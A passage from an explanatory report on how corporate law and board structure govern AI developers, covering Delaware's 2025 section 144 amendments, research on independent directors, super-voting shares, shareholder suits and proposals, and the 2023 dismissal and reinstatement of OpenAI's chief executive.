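Delaware's legislature had meanwhile made findings like McCormick's harder to obtain by amending section 144 of the state's corporate code in March 2025. Under the new text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a court must presume that a listed company's director is disinterested if the director is not a party to the disputed deal and the board has found that the director meets the exchange's independence criteria. According to Haynes Boone's *Delaware's Corporate Law Reform*, a shareholder can overcome this presumption only with substantial and particularized facts showing a material interest or relationship. The amendment also prevents someone with less than a third of the votes from being treated as a controlling shareholder unless that person can elect most of the board, so Musk's 21.9% would no longer have been enough.

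The Court of Chancery first interpreted the presumption on 15 June 2026, in *Ayers v. Foley*. A shareholder had challenged a special share award to a company's founder and chairman, and the pay the outside directors had given themselves. *Delaware Chancery Interprets New Section 144's Presumption of Disinterestedness* (2026) reports that the defendants conceded the directors had an interest in their own pay.

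The ruling has wider importance because it affects a preliminary step that every derivative suit must pass. The claim belongs to the company, so a shareholder must normally ask the board to sue or show that the directors could not consider the request impartially. *Chancery Provides First Interpretation of Recently Amended DGCL Section 144* (2026) explains that the court held that the new presumption applies at this step too. *Delaware's First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes this as a new, higher standard for such complaints.

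A shareholder now needs detailed evidence of a friendship or shared investment before the trial process that would normally uncover it. Facts like Gracias's billion-dollar stake might still be enough. The presumption does not cover unlisted companies, whose directors remain fully subject to the older and wider inquiry, as Bell, Kristy and Grasso point out in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Rescission*. Going public would therefore give the directors of an AI developer incorporated in Delaware some protection. Companies can also leave the state, as Tesla did when it moved its legal home to Texas after McCormick's ruling.

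### What independent directors change

Michael Weisbach's *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover* (1988) provided some of the earliest evidence that outsiders make dismissals more likely. He studied 367 NYSE companies between 1974 and 1983, counting directors as outsiders only if they neither worked for the company nor had extensive dealings with it. He compared boards where outsiders held at least 60% of the seats with boards where they held 40% or less. Poor share returns and falling profits predicted a chief executive's resignation more strongly where outsiders dominated, and company size, industry and ownership did not explain the difference.

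Boards dominated by insiders have since become rare at large US companies, so Weisbach's comparison offers little evidence on whether a board that is 90% independent does better than one that is 70% independent. His result also concerns dismissals rather than profits. Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black looked at long-term performance in *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance* (2002), using data on 934 large US companies. They found that companies with more independent boards did no better than others. Unprofitable companies tended to add independent directors, but they found no evidence that this helped.

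One possible reason is that many directors who pass the formal tests are not independent in practice. Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Seoyoung Kim tested this in *It Pays to Have Friends* (2009), which covers the 100 largest US companies between 1996 and 2005. They looked for what directors had in common with the chief executive, such as a university, military service, a home region or a mutual acquaintance. By the usual definition, 87% of boards were independent, but only 62% were when directors also had to be free of close social ties to the chief executive. Boards that met the stricter definition paid their chief executives less and were more likely to replace them after poor results.

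Shared background is a rough measure of friendship, since two people can attend the same university and never meet. But if many of the pairs were strangers, that would tend to make any effect of friendship harder to detect, which makes the differences Hwang and Kim found more persuasive.

Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen studied another source of loyalty in *Co-opted Boards* (2014). Using US companies from 1996 to 2010, they calculated the share of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. As that share rose, chief executives were paid more and were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive took office was a better predictor of strict supervision than the usual count of independent directors.

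If an AI developer's founder has always been its chief executive, every director joined after the chief executive did, so by this measure the whole board is co-opted, however many directors are formally independent. The measure works best where the chief executive is also the controlling shareholder, because independent directors then owe their seats to the person they supervise. It works less well where someone other than the chief executive picks the directors, as the trust does for most of Anthropic's board.

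Adding outside directors can do a company more harm than good when they know too little about it. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), by Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas, tests this using a change in US regulation. After the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere, a 2002 law and new exchange rules forced some companies to add independent directors. Because the boards had not chosen these changes, the study avoids much of the selection problem in Bhagat and Black's data. Performance improved after outsiders joined companies that were easy to learn about, but worsened at those that were hard to learn about.

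They judged how hard a company was to learn about by how many financial analysts followed it and how much the analysts' forecasts differed from one another and from the actual results. These measures cover financial information, and nobody has built an equivalent for the safety of AI models. Still, an unlisted developer with unreleased models and secret training methods is hard for an outsider to understand. On this evidence, adding independent directors to its board could do harm unless they also get a better source of information.

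### When directors have money in other AI companies

Choosing directors who already understand AI would reduce the information problem, but such people often have competing interests. In 2023 reporters drew attention to three venture capitalists on the boards of large technology companies: Reid Hoffman at Microsoft, Marc Andreessen at Meta and John Doerr at Alphabet. All three had links to firms that were investing in AI start-ups.

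Hoffman had the most obvious overlap. He sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI until March 2023, when he left OpenAI's board because of his firm's investments in other AI companies. He had also co-founded Inflection AI, a rival developer, in 2022. In March 2024 Microsoft, where Hoffman was still a director, hired most of Inflection's staff and agreed to pay the company about $650 million, largely to license its technology.

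Similar situations have arisen at the other two companies:

- **Meta:** Andreessen's firm invested in OpenAI, and in 2024 in xAI and the French developer Mistral, all of which compete with Meta's own models. In 2025 it led a $2 billion investment in Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up from which Meta hired a co-founder a few months later.
- **Alphabet:** Kleiner Perkins, which Doerr chairs, led an investment in the coding start-up Codeium in 2024. The company later renamed itself Windsurf, and in 2025 Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license its technology and hire its chief executive. Doerr had stopped making new investments for the firm in 2016, so his own gain may have been small.

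None of this is evidence that the directors influenced these deals. A board can, and usually does, keep a director with a conflict out of the discussion and the vote. This works well for a single purchase, but less well when a director of an AI developer has invested in a competitor. Decisions about release dates, prices and safety testing all affect the competitor too, so a director who stepped aside from all of them would miss most of the board's work.

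Directors can also be suppliers or customers. Adebayo Ogunlesi, who joined OpenAI's board in January 2025, runs Global Infrastructure Partners, an investment firm owned by BlackRock. That October, his firm and other investors agreed to buy a data centre operator for about $40 billion. Bret Taylor, who became OpenAI's chair in November 2023, co-founded Sierra, which sells customer service software built on AI models. Adam D'Angelo, an OpenAI director since 2018, runs Quora, whose Poe app offers models from OpenAI and its rivals. A supplier gains if the developer keeps expanding, while a customer benefits from early access and low prices. Either might hesitate to support a long safety pause.

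The companies have since become so entangled that it is hard to say which are rivals. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed to buying $30 billion of computing services from Microsoft. A Microsoft director with no personal investments would still have to consider OpenAI as an investment, a customer and a competitor. When SpaceX, a rocket company, took over xAI in February 2026, xAI's investors received SpaceX shares, so directors of other companies who had invested in xAI acquired an interest in SpaceX.

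US antitrust law generally forbids one person from sitting on the boards of two competing corporations, but it does not stop a director from owning part of a competitor. Excluding everyone with a financial interest in AI would leave mostly candidates who know little about it. A more practical rule would require directors to disclose their AI investments publicly and a majority of the board to have none.

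### A source of information that managers do not control

Directors with no conflicts still need to know what is happening inside the company. Managers at the ice cream maker Blue Bell received repeated warnings about listeria in its plants, but the minutes contain no record that the full board heard them. Contaminated ice cream later killed three people. Better-informed directors might have acted sooner. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors to proceed because the board appeared to have no system for monitoring food safety, the company's most important risk. OpenAI's directors also complained in 2023 that they had not been told important facts.

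In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed that these labs set up internal audit teams, whose members are employees who check how well the company manages its risks and report directly to the board. Banks and other large companies have had such teams for decades. Usually, the people developing a product are responsible for its risks, separate risk and safety staff advise and challenge them, and internal auditors check whether both groups are doing their jobs. To protect the auditors from pressure, the board approves who is appointed to lead them and whether that person can be dismissed.

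The team would not necessarily test AI models itself. At Tarn AI, it might check whether the testers had enough time and access, whether the company followed its own release policy, and whether anyone had softened the testers' report before it reached the founder. It could then report its findings to the independent directors without her permission. Schuett also suggests it could receive reports from whistleblowers.

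In 2002 internal auditors at the telecoms company WorldCom noticed that the company was recording ordinary costs as investments, which inflated its profits by billions of dollars. The finance chief asked them to delay their work. Cynthia Cooper, who led the auditors, went to the chair of the board's audit committee instead, and the company dismissed the finance chief within weeks.

NYSE requires listed companies to have an internal audit function within a year of listing. It also requires the audit committee to meet the internal auditors separately from managers, because problems may come up in private that would not come up with managers present. Nasdaq has no such requirement. The NYSE rule covers risk management in general, but a company could satisfy it with a team of accountants who never review safety tests.

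Schuett acknowledges that an internal audit team is expensive and slows other people's work. He also acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence that internal audit delivers the benefits he describes, and that these depend largely on whether the auditors are able and willing to find problems. He presents internal audit as one additional layer of protection. AI developers would also struggle to recruit auditors, because few people understand both auditing and advanced AI, and those who do could probably earn more building models.

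Auditors are also employees. They may be reluctant to embarrass colleagues, and they often own shares that would lose value if a release were delayed. Giving the board control over the head of audit's job and budget reduces the pressure from managers, but it offers little protection if the chief executive controls the board. A founder with most of the votes could replace the board and have the new one dismiss the author of an unwelcome report.

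## What do super-voting shares leave for the board and other shareholders to decide?

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the founder needs only a little over 9% of the equity to hold most of the votes. The board can still dismiss the founder, stop a product release or refuse a deal, but the founder can then replace the directors and have the decision reversed.

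Other shareholders can sue, make proposals or sell their shares. Delaware and Texas both made it harder to sue in 2025, and in 2026 the SEC proposed to scrap the federal rule on shareholder proposals. Investors seem to value founder control in the first years after a company lists its shares, but on average that advantage disappears within a decade.

### How a small stake becomes a majority

Suppose a founder owns a fraction *f* of the equity, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everyone else holds one-vote shares. She has 10*f* votes for every 1 − *f* that the others have, so her share of the votes is:

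10*f* / (10*f* + 1 − *f*) = 10*f* / (1 + 9*f*)

This passes one half once *f* is more than 1/11, or just over 9.1%.

| Founder's share of the equity | Founder's share of the votes |
|---|---|
| 5% | 34% |
| 9.1% | 50% |
| 15% | 64% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 30% | 81% |

Tarn AI's founder started with 15% of the votes. If her shares had carried ten votes each, she would have had 64% and could have replaced the board from the start.

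Super-voting shares normally turn into one-vote shares when their holder sells them, which can increase the voting power of a founder who keeps hers. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company's equity and the early investors together own another 10%, all in ten-vote shares, while the remaining shares carry one vote each. The founder has about 36% of the votes. If the investors sell all their shares, she has about 53% without buying any.

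Raising money has the opposite effect, unless the new shares carry no votes. A founder with 12% of the equity in ten-vote shares has 58% of the votes. If the company doubles its share count by issuing one-vote shares, she drops to 39%. If it issues non-voting shares instead, she keeps her 58% with only 6% of the equity. Google adopted a plan for non-voting shares in 2012, which let it keep raising capital without weakening its founders' control (Bebchuk and Hamdani, *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders*, 2017). *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) says Google's 2004 listing had already shown other founders that investors would buy shares that left founders in control.

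### Which independence rules a controlled company may skip

The stock exchanges treat a company as controlled if one person, group or company has more than 50% of the votes for electing directors. The test ignores equity, so a company can qualify even if its founder holds only a tenth of the equity. Bebchuk and Hamdani counted 220 companies in the Russell 3000 that had a shareholder with more than half the votes at the end of 2016, and another 159 that had one with more than 30%. Delaware's courts can treat a shareholder with one third of the votes as controlling if the shareholder also has managerial power. A holder of ten-vote shares needs only about 4.8% of the equity to have one third of the votes.

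Dastin, Kerber and Wang reported for Reuters in April 2026 that SpaceX had told prospective investors it would keep controlled company status after listing its shares. It could therefore skip the rules on having a majority of independent directors and on pay and nominations committees, but not the rule on audit committees. Nasdaq also requires the independent directors of a controlled company to meet regularly without managers.

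A company can qualify for these exemptions without using them. Meta, for example, is a controlled company, but most of its directors are independent. A 2024 study by the National Association of Corporate Directors, cited by Dastin and colleagues, found that insiders held a majority on only 3% to 4% of Russell 3000 boards.

An independent nominations committee may add less at a controlled company than elsewhere, because the founder can vote down anyone it proposes. An independent pay committee has more to do, because it decides what the founder earns. David Larcker, who studies corporate governance at Stanford, told Reuters that controlled company status could give SpaceX more flexibility over pay and avoid some of Tesla's legal trouble. That status exempts a company only from the exchange's rules, though, so shareholders may still be able to challenge a founder's pay award in court.

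### What directors can do before the founder replaces them

Directors keep all of a board's powers until they are removed, and how quickly that can happen depends on the company's governing documents. Delaware shareholders can act in writing, without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it, so a shareholder with a majority of the votes may be able to replace a board within a day.

Eddie Lampert, the majority shareholder of the retailer Sears Hometown, used this power in 2019. A committee of independent directors was preparing to liquidate one of the company's two main businesses, which he thought would destroy value. He removed two directors in writing and changed the bylaws so that a liquidation would need the support of 90% of the board at two meetings at least 30 business days apart. The Court of Chancery held in 2024 that he had acted lawfully, because he had reasonable grounds to believe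 the plan would harm the company. But it ordered him and his firm to pay about $18 million because he later bought out the other shareholders at too low a price.

In 2018, CBS's directors tried to reduce the voting power of National Amusements, the Redstone family's holding company, because they feared it would force CBS to merge with Viacom. National Amusements had about 80% of the votes with about 10% of the equity. The directors planned to give voting shares to every shareholder, which would have cut its share of the votes to about 17%. National Amusements changed the bylaws so that such a step would need approval from 90% of the board. The Court of Chancery declined to restrain National Amusements while the directors went ahead with their plan. The two sides settled that September, and CBS merged with Viacom in 2019.

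Directors have more leverage when the founder needs their approval. If she wants the company to buy one of her other businesses or grant her more shares, she gains legal protection when disinterested directors negotiate and approve the deal. She does not need that protection to release a product.

A director can also resign and explain why. If a director of a listed company resigns over a disagreement about its operations, policies or practices, SEC rules require the company to report the disagreement within four business days and file any letter the director sends about it. Unlisted developers have no such duty, and a director who resigns loses any further say in the company. But a letter about an unsafe AI model could reach staff, customers and regulators, whose decisions do not depend on the founder's votes.

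Other shareholders can decide very little on their own. Delaware law gives each class of shares a separate vote on charter changes that would harm that class's rights. The state's Supreme Court read this narrowly in 2024, holding that owners of non-voting shares in Fox and Snap had no separate vote on a change that shielded executives from some lawsuits.

### Would directors whom the founder elected resist?

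Bebchuk and Hamdani argue that independent directors of a controlled company have good reasons to side with the controller and few to protect other investors, because the controller decides who joins the board and who stays. They compare this formal and complete influence with the informal influence that chief executives had over who became a director at companies without a controller. Reformers gave nominations at those companies to independent committees and strengthened shareholders' votes, partly because the chief executives had too much influence.

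Bebchuk and Hamdani accept that integrity and legal duties influence directors, along with the wish to keep their seats. They cite studies from Korea, Taiwan, India and China suggesting that adding independent directors can raise the value of controlled companies. But they argue that company law does not rely on integrity alone anywhere else.

They would give public investors a say over a few directors, whom they call "enhanced-independence" directors. At a minimum, investors could veto the appointment, re-election or removal of these directors. In a stronger version, investors would decide on re-election and removal. These directors would take the lead in vetting deals where the controller's interests conflict with those of other investors, but would have no special role in anything else. The American Stock Exchange once required such measures at some dual-class companies, and the United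 Kingdom, Italy and Israel have introduced them more recently. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) have since built on the idea in an article on controlling shareholders.

At Google, a committee of independent directors negotiated the 2012 plan for non-voting shares. Bebchuk and Hamdani think two directors whom outside shareholders had elected, or at least could have vetoed, would have had more reason to resist it. They also think approval by such directors would have given investors better evidence of whether the plan was fair.

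The proposal would do little for AI safety as it stands. Bebchuk and Hamdani don't define exactly which decisions are conflicted and which are ordinary business, but releasing a risky model would normally count as business strategy, which they want to leave to the controller. Public investors might also choose directors who favour faster releases. A company could give the directors chosen by public investors a veto over safety decisions, but it would need the founder's votes to write that into the charter.

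### The case for founder control

Hamdani also co-wrote a defence of founder control, *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (Goshen and Hamdani, 2016). Goshen and Hamdani argue that founders want control so that they can carry out a plan that investors cannot yet judge, and reject the usual view that founders want it to take money from other shareholders. Poor results might come from a bad founder, bad luck or a good plan that needs more time, and investors who can't tell which may give up too early. If the plan works, all shareholders gain in proportion to what they own.

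Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. The investors who controlled his first car company wanted to start selling at once, while he wanted to perfect the design, and they eventually shut the company down. The investors in his second company replaced him. He insisted on keeping control of his third, the Ford Motor Company, and it became one of the most successful businesses in history. They acknowledge that this does not prove founders right. The second company, renamed Cadillac, also succeeded, with a car that Ford had designed.

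They make a similar concession about dual-class shares, which they place at the extreme of a range where the founder has the most freedom to pursue a plan and investors have the least protection if the founder is lazy, mistaken or dishonest. A controller who owns most of the equity as well as most of the votes has less to gain by taking from the other shareholders. The two papers that Hamdani co-wrote are therefore more similar than they seem, since both favor leaving strategy to the founder and having outside checks on deals in which the founder has a conflict of interest.

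*Rethinking Control in American Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) warns that a founder may pursue a costly and fanciful vision that increases the founder's personal impact but exposes the company to too much risk.

Founder control could help or harm safety at an AI developer. A founder with most of the votes could hold back a model that investors want on the market, much as Ford held back his cars, or release one that every independent director wants to delay. Goshen and Hamdani's argument covers shareholders' financial returns but not harm to people outside the company.

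### How founder control affects company value

Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick compiled a comprehensive list of US dual-class companies for *Extreme Governance* (2010). These made up about 6% of listed companies between 1995 and 2002. Their insiders held, on average, about 60% of the votes and 40% of the equity. Companies were worth more when insiders had more of the equity, and less when insiders had more of the votes.

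Founders who insist on extra votes may differ from other founders in ways that also affect a company's value. The study therefore used characteristics that made a company more likely to choose dual-class shares but should not have directly affected its later value, such as whether its name included a person's name. The estimates were similar in size but statistically weaker, so the study provides some evidence that extra votes reduce a company's value, but it isn't conclusive.

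Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009) that the further insiders' votes exceeded their share of the equity, the more chief executives earned and the more often companies made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value. Investors also valued these companies' cash less, as if they expected managers to waste some of it. A founder who controls a company with 10% of the equity loses only 10 cents of every dollar it wastes, compared with 40 cents for a founder who owns 40%.

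The age of the company also matters. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018). Dual-class companies tended to be worth more when they listed, but on average the premium disappeared within six to nine years and then became a discount. Founders often sell shares over time while keeping most of their votes, which widens the gap between votes and ownership that Masulis, Wang and Xie studied.

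The early premium may have little to do with the votes. Goshen and Hamdani note that a founder with an especially appealing idea or a strong record can bargain for better terms, so investors may be paying for the idea despite the super-voting shares. This explains the later discount less well, unless the best ideas also lose their value fastest. The average is also a poor guide to any one company. Alphabet and Meta listed more than nine years ago with founders in control, and both are among the most valuable companies in the world.

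### Sunset clauses

Because founder control may become less useful with time, a company can agree in advance to end it. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued for this in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). The best leader for a company when it lists may not be the best one 20 years later, because markets change, founders age and heirs may inherit the shares. They do not expect founders to give up control when they should, because a founder with a small stake would lose all the personal benefits of control and get little of the gain from ending it. They cite Sumner Redstone, who controlled Viacom and CBS into his nineties while people close to him argued in court over his mental capacity.

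Bebchuk and Kastiel propose a sunset clause that ends the extra votes after a fixed period, such as 10 or 15 years, unless shareholders unconnected to the founder vote to extend it. Other sunset clauses take effect when the founder dies, leaves the company or owns less than a set share of the equity. Jill Fisch and Steven Davidoff Solomon, in *The Problem of Sunsets* (2019), prefer these. They consider a fixed date arbitrary and warn that a founder about to lose control might behave worse.

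Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, presented some supporting evidence in 2018. Seven or more years after listing, companies whose founders had permanent extra votes traded at a significant discount to those with sunset clauses. But founders who expect to do well may be more willing to accept a sunset clause, which could explain part of the difference.

An AI developer might make its riskiest decisions well before a ten-year sunset clause takes effect. The clause also removes only the extra votes. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that star chief executives have significant power over boards that does not come from formal influence over who becomes a director. Tesla's directors deferred to Musk although he held far less than a majority of the votes.

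### Delaware's safe harbours for controllers

Delaware courts had for years been the main check on deals between a company and its controller. Under the "entire fairness" standard, the defendants had to prove to a judge that both the process and the price were fair. In 2014 the Delaware Supreme Court held that a controller buying out the other shareholders could avoid this review if the deal was approved by both a committee of independent directors and a vote of the other shareholders. In *In re Match Group* (2024), the court held that other deals giving a controller a special benefit also needed both approvals to avoid the review.

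This strict review had critics even before the legislature acted. In *Control and Its Discontents*, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2024) argued that the economic and theoretical case for it was weak for transactions other than buyouts and similar deals, especially when controllers were only using their rights as shareholders. Legislators also feared that companies would leave the state.

Delaware responded in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21, which also created the presumption that directors of many listed companies are disinterested. The law offers "safe harbours", procedures that protect a deal from challenge if the company follows them.

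| Deal | Safeguards needed after *Match* | Safeguards needed after SB 21 |
|---|---|---|
| The controller buys out the other shareholders | Committee and shareholder vote | Committee and shareholder vote |
| Other deals that benefit the controller | Committee and shareholder vote | Committee or shareholder vote |

The choice between a committee and a vote matters most where the founder has elected the whole board. Two directors whom the board considers disinterested can now approve a large share award to the founder without a vote by the other shareholders. Bebchuk and Hamdani consider such directors badly placed to resist. The law also frees controllers from paying damages for mere carelessness. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds SB 21!* (2026) notes that it limits shareholders' demands for company records too. Shareholders may therefore have less evidence when they decide whether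 to sue.

In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*, a shareholder argued that the law was unconstitutional. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld it on 27 February 2026, according to Klehr's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026). The justices found that the Court of Chancery could still hear claims that directors or controllers had breached their duties, as Alston & Bird's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21 Safe Harbor* explains. They also allowed the law to apply to earlier events because the legislature had expressly said it should.

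*Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (Larkin, Micheletti et al., 2026) advises companies to have either disinterested directors or the other shareholders approve deals with controlling shareholders. If a deal qualifies for a safe harbour, a judge can neither block it nor award damages. But the safe harbours cover only decisions in which someone has a conflicting interest, so they would not protect directors who ignored warnings about a dangerous AI model. Those directors would still face the kind of claim that Blue Bell's directors faced over listeria.

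### Derivative suits and the Texas threshold

A shareholder doesn't need any votes to bring a derivative suit, which makes it useful against a founder who holds most of them. Richard Tornetta owned nine Tesla shares when he challenged Musk's pay award. Any money recovered goes to the company, and the court can order the company to pay the shareholder's lawyers.

In May 2025, Texas gave companies a way to avoid suits like his. According to the law firm Sidley, Senate Bill 29 lets a listed company set a minimum holding, of up to 3% of its shares, for shareholders who bring a derivative suit, though several can combine their holdings to reach it. Tesla, by then a Texas company, adopted the 3% threshold the same month.

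A federal court enforced the law for the first time on 17 March 2026. Vladimir Gusinsky held 100 of Southwest Airlines' roughly 491 million shares when he sued its directors, according to Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026). He needed about 14.7 million. Southwest had adopted the threshold in a bylaw after he asked its board to act but before he sued. The judge held that a derivative suit starts only when a complaint is filed, so the bylaw applied, according to Berman Tabacco's *Texas Court Enforces New Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Suits*. Foley's *Gusinsky v. Reynolds and What SB 29 Means for Texas Corporate Law* adds that accusing the directors of breaching their duties did not exempt him from the threshold. This is one trial judge's decision, and other courts could disagree.

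An ownership threshold blocks derivative suits that people with almost nothing at stake bring mainly to earn their lawyers a fee. It also blocks well-founded claims unless a large investor joins. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% threshold would require $30 billion of stock. If the founder owned 40% of the shares, the other shareholders would have to assemble 5% of the remaining shares. The largest fund managers own more than 3% of many companies, but they rarely bring derivative suits.

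### Shareholder proposals

Since 1942, a federal rule now called Rule 14a-8 has let qualifying shareholders put proposals in the voting papers a company sends to all its shareholders. The company can exclude a proposal on any of 13 grounds, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8* (2026). Otherwise, the proposal appears on the same voting card as the election of directors, and the shareholder does not have to pay to send it to the others.

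A shareholder proposal cannot pass if a founder with most of the votes opposes it. If the founder has 71%, the proposal can get at most 29%, even if every other shareholder supports it. Directors can still learn from the result what the other shareholders think. If a founder with 60% of the votes opposes a proposal and it gets 20%, then half of the remaining votes were in favour, assuming that everyone voted. An independent director who wants to challenge the founder can cite that figure.

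The SEC has been withdrawing from this process since late 2025. Companies that wanted to leave out a shareholder proposal used to ask SEC staff to confirm that they would not object. In November 2025 the staff stopped answering these requests unless the company argued that the proposal was improper under state law. They ended that exception on 14 August 2026, as Keel, May and colleagues (2026) report in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*. Shareholders filed about 20% fewer proposals in the 2025–2026 season and turned to litigation more often, according to a summary in Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty*.

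A month later the SEC proposed to abolish the shareholder proposal rule. The SEC (2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal authority and may have discouraged states from writing their own rules. Without it, a shareholder could still raise a proposal at a meeting, but would generally have to prepare and send out separate voting papers, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Rescinding The Federal Shareholder Proposal Rule*.

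A second change would make such a campaign harder to win. Many shareholders return the company's proxy card and let managers vote on their behalf. Managers cannot now use those votes against an outside proposal if its sponsor has canvassed enough shareholders. The SEC's plan would let them, except with the shares of anyone who ticks a box to refuse.

Comments on the plan were due by 20 November 2026. BCLP's *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026) considers adoption likely because Republicans appointed all the current commissioners. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) expects litigation over whether the rule exceeds the SEC's authority. Corso's *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits* (2026) reports that some commenters warned that shareholders who cannot make proposals will sue instead. At a Texas company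 with a 3% ownership threshold for derivative suits, many of these shareholders could not bring one.

A 2025 Texas law also allows listed companies based in the state to require the sponsor of a shareholder proposal to hold $1 million of shares or 3% of the votes for six months, and to canvass the holders of at least 67% of the votes. If a founder has more than a third of the votes, the sponsor cannot reach 67% without canvassing the founder. A company probably could not use these limits to keep a qualifying proposal off its proxy card while the federal rule stands, but the rule will no longer prevent this if the SEC abolishes it.

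## Why did OpenAI's board dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, and why was he reinstated?

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Altman held no direct stake in the company, so he had no super-voting shares with which to replace the directors, and the directors had no shareholders to answer to. Four days later the directors agreed to reinstate him, and three of the four who had voted against him gave up their seats.

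The directors said they dismissed Altman because they could no longer trust what he told them. Two of his most senior colleagues have since testified under oath to similar doubts. He was reinstated because almost the entire staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the directors had neither explained their decision nor found a successor the staff would accept. The evidence supports the directors' distrust more strongly than the way they acted on it.

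### A board with full control and three empty seats

In 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit with a for-profit subsidiary. The subsidiary had raised billions of dollars from investors, but the nonprofit's directors controlled it and were supposed to put OpenAI's mission, advanced AI that benefits all of humanity, ahead of investors' returns. The subsidiary advised investors in its operating agreement to think of their money as something like a donation. Investors could not vote for directors. The directors chose their own successors, and a majority of them could remove the chief executive or a fellow director.

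| Director | Main job | Vote on Altman | After the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman (chair) | President of OpenAI | Took no part | Returned as president, without a board seat |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Took no part | Returned as chief executive, without a board seat until March 2024 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Remove | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Remove | Stayed on the board |
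| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Remove | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | Remove | Left the board |

OpenAI had separate people as chair and chief executive, but Brockman, the chair, was hardly independent. He had co-founded OpenAI with Altman, and as its president he worked under the person he was supposed to supervise. The three directors from outside the company had no such ties. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley had served on the board since November 2018, almost as long as D'Angelo.

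Three other directors (Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd) had left during 2023, and the remaining six had not replaced them. Removing Altman therefore took four votes instead of the five needed on a board of nine. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, whom Willison (2023) quotes, argued that the vacancies also explain why the dispute escalated. If Altman had got Toner off the board, he would have had a temporary majority and could have appointed friendly directors, who could then have appointed more. That majority depended on Sutskever siding with Altman and Brockman, as Altman may well have expected.

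### From dismissal to return

On Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call at noon from Las Vegas, where he had gone for a Formula 1 race. Every director except Brockman was on the call, Fortune (2023) reported, citing Brockman's account. Sutskever told Altman that the board was dismissing him. Altman asked how he could help, according to Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as retold in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).

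The board also removed Brockman as chair and director but wanted him to stay as president. He resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. In its announcement, the board said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. It gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did.

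On Saturday Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the board had not dismissed Altman because of malfeasance or the company's finances, safety or security. He called the dispute a breakdown in communication. By then, investors and executives were pressing for Altman's return. Sutskever later testified that over that weekend the other directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. He said he opposed the idea, and that it went no further after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

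Altman came to OpenAI's office on Sunday to negotiate. Murati was trying to bring him back, so the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. Late that night Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

By Monday hundreds of employees had threatened to join them, according to the notes to Decoder's *Chaos at OpenAI* (2023), a podcast recorded that day. In an open letter, they demanded that the directors reinstate both men and resign, and wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone who wanted to move. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Murati signed first. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's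 actions.

After Sutskever changed his mind, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held three of the board's four remaining votes and could legally have kept Altman out. Late on Tuesday they agreed to his return. In exchange, Altman and Brockman stayed off the new board for the time being, and Altman accepted an independent investigation. D'Angelo kept his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. OpenAI confirmed the arrangement on 29 November and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer on the board.

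### The directors' complaints and Altman's answers

Toner first explained the decision in December 2023, when she told the *Wall Street Journal* that the board had acted because of a lack of trust and not because of AI safety, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. Nothing published since then supports the theory, common at the time, that the directors had learned of a dangerous new model.

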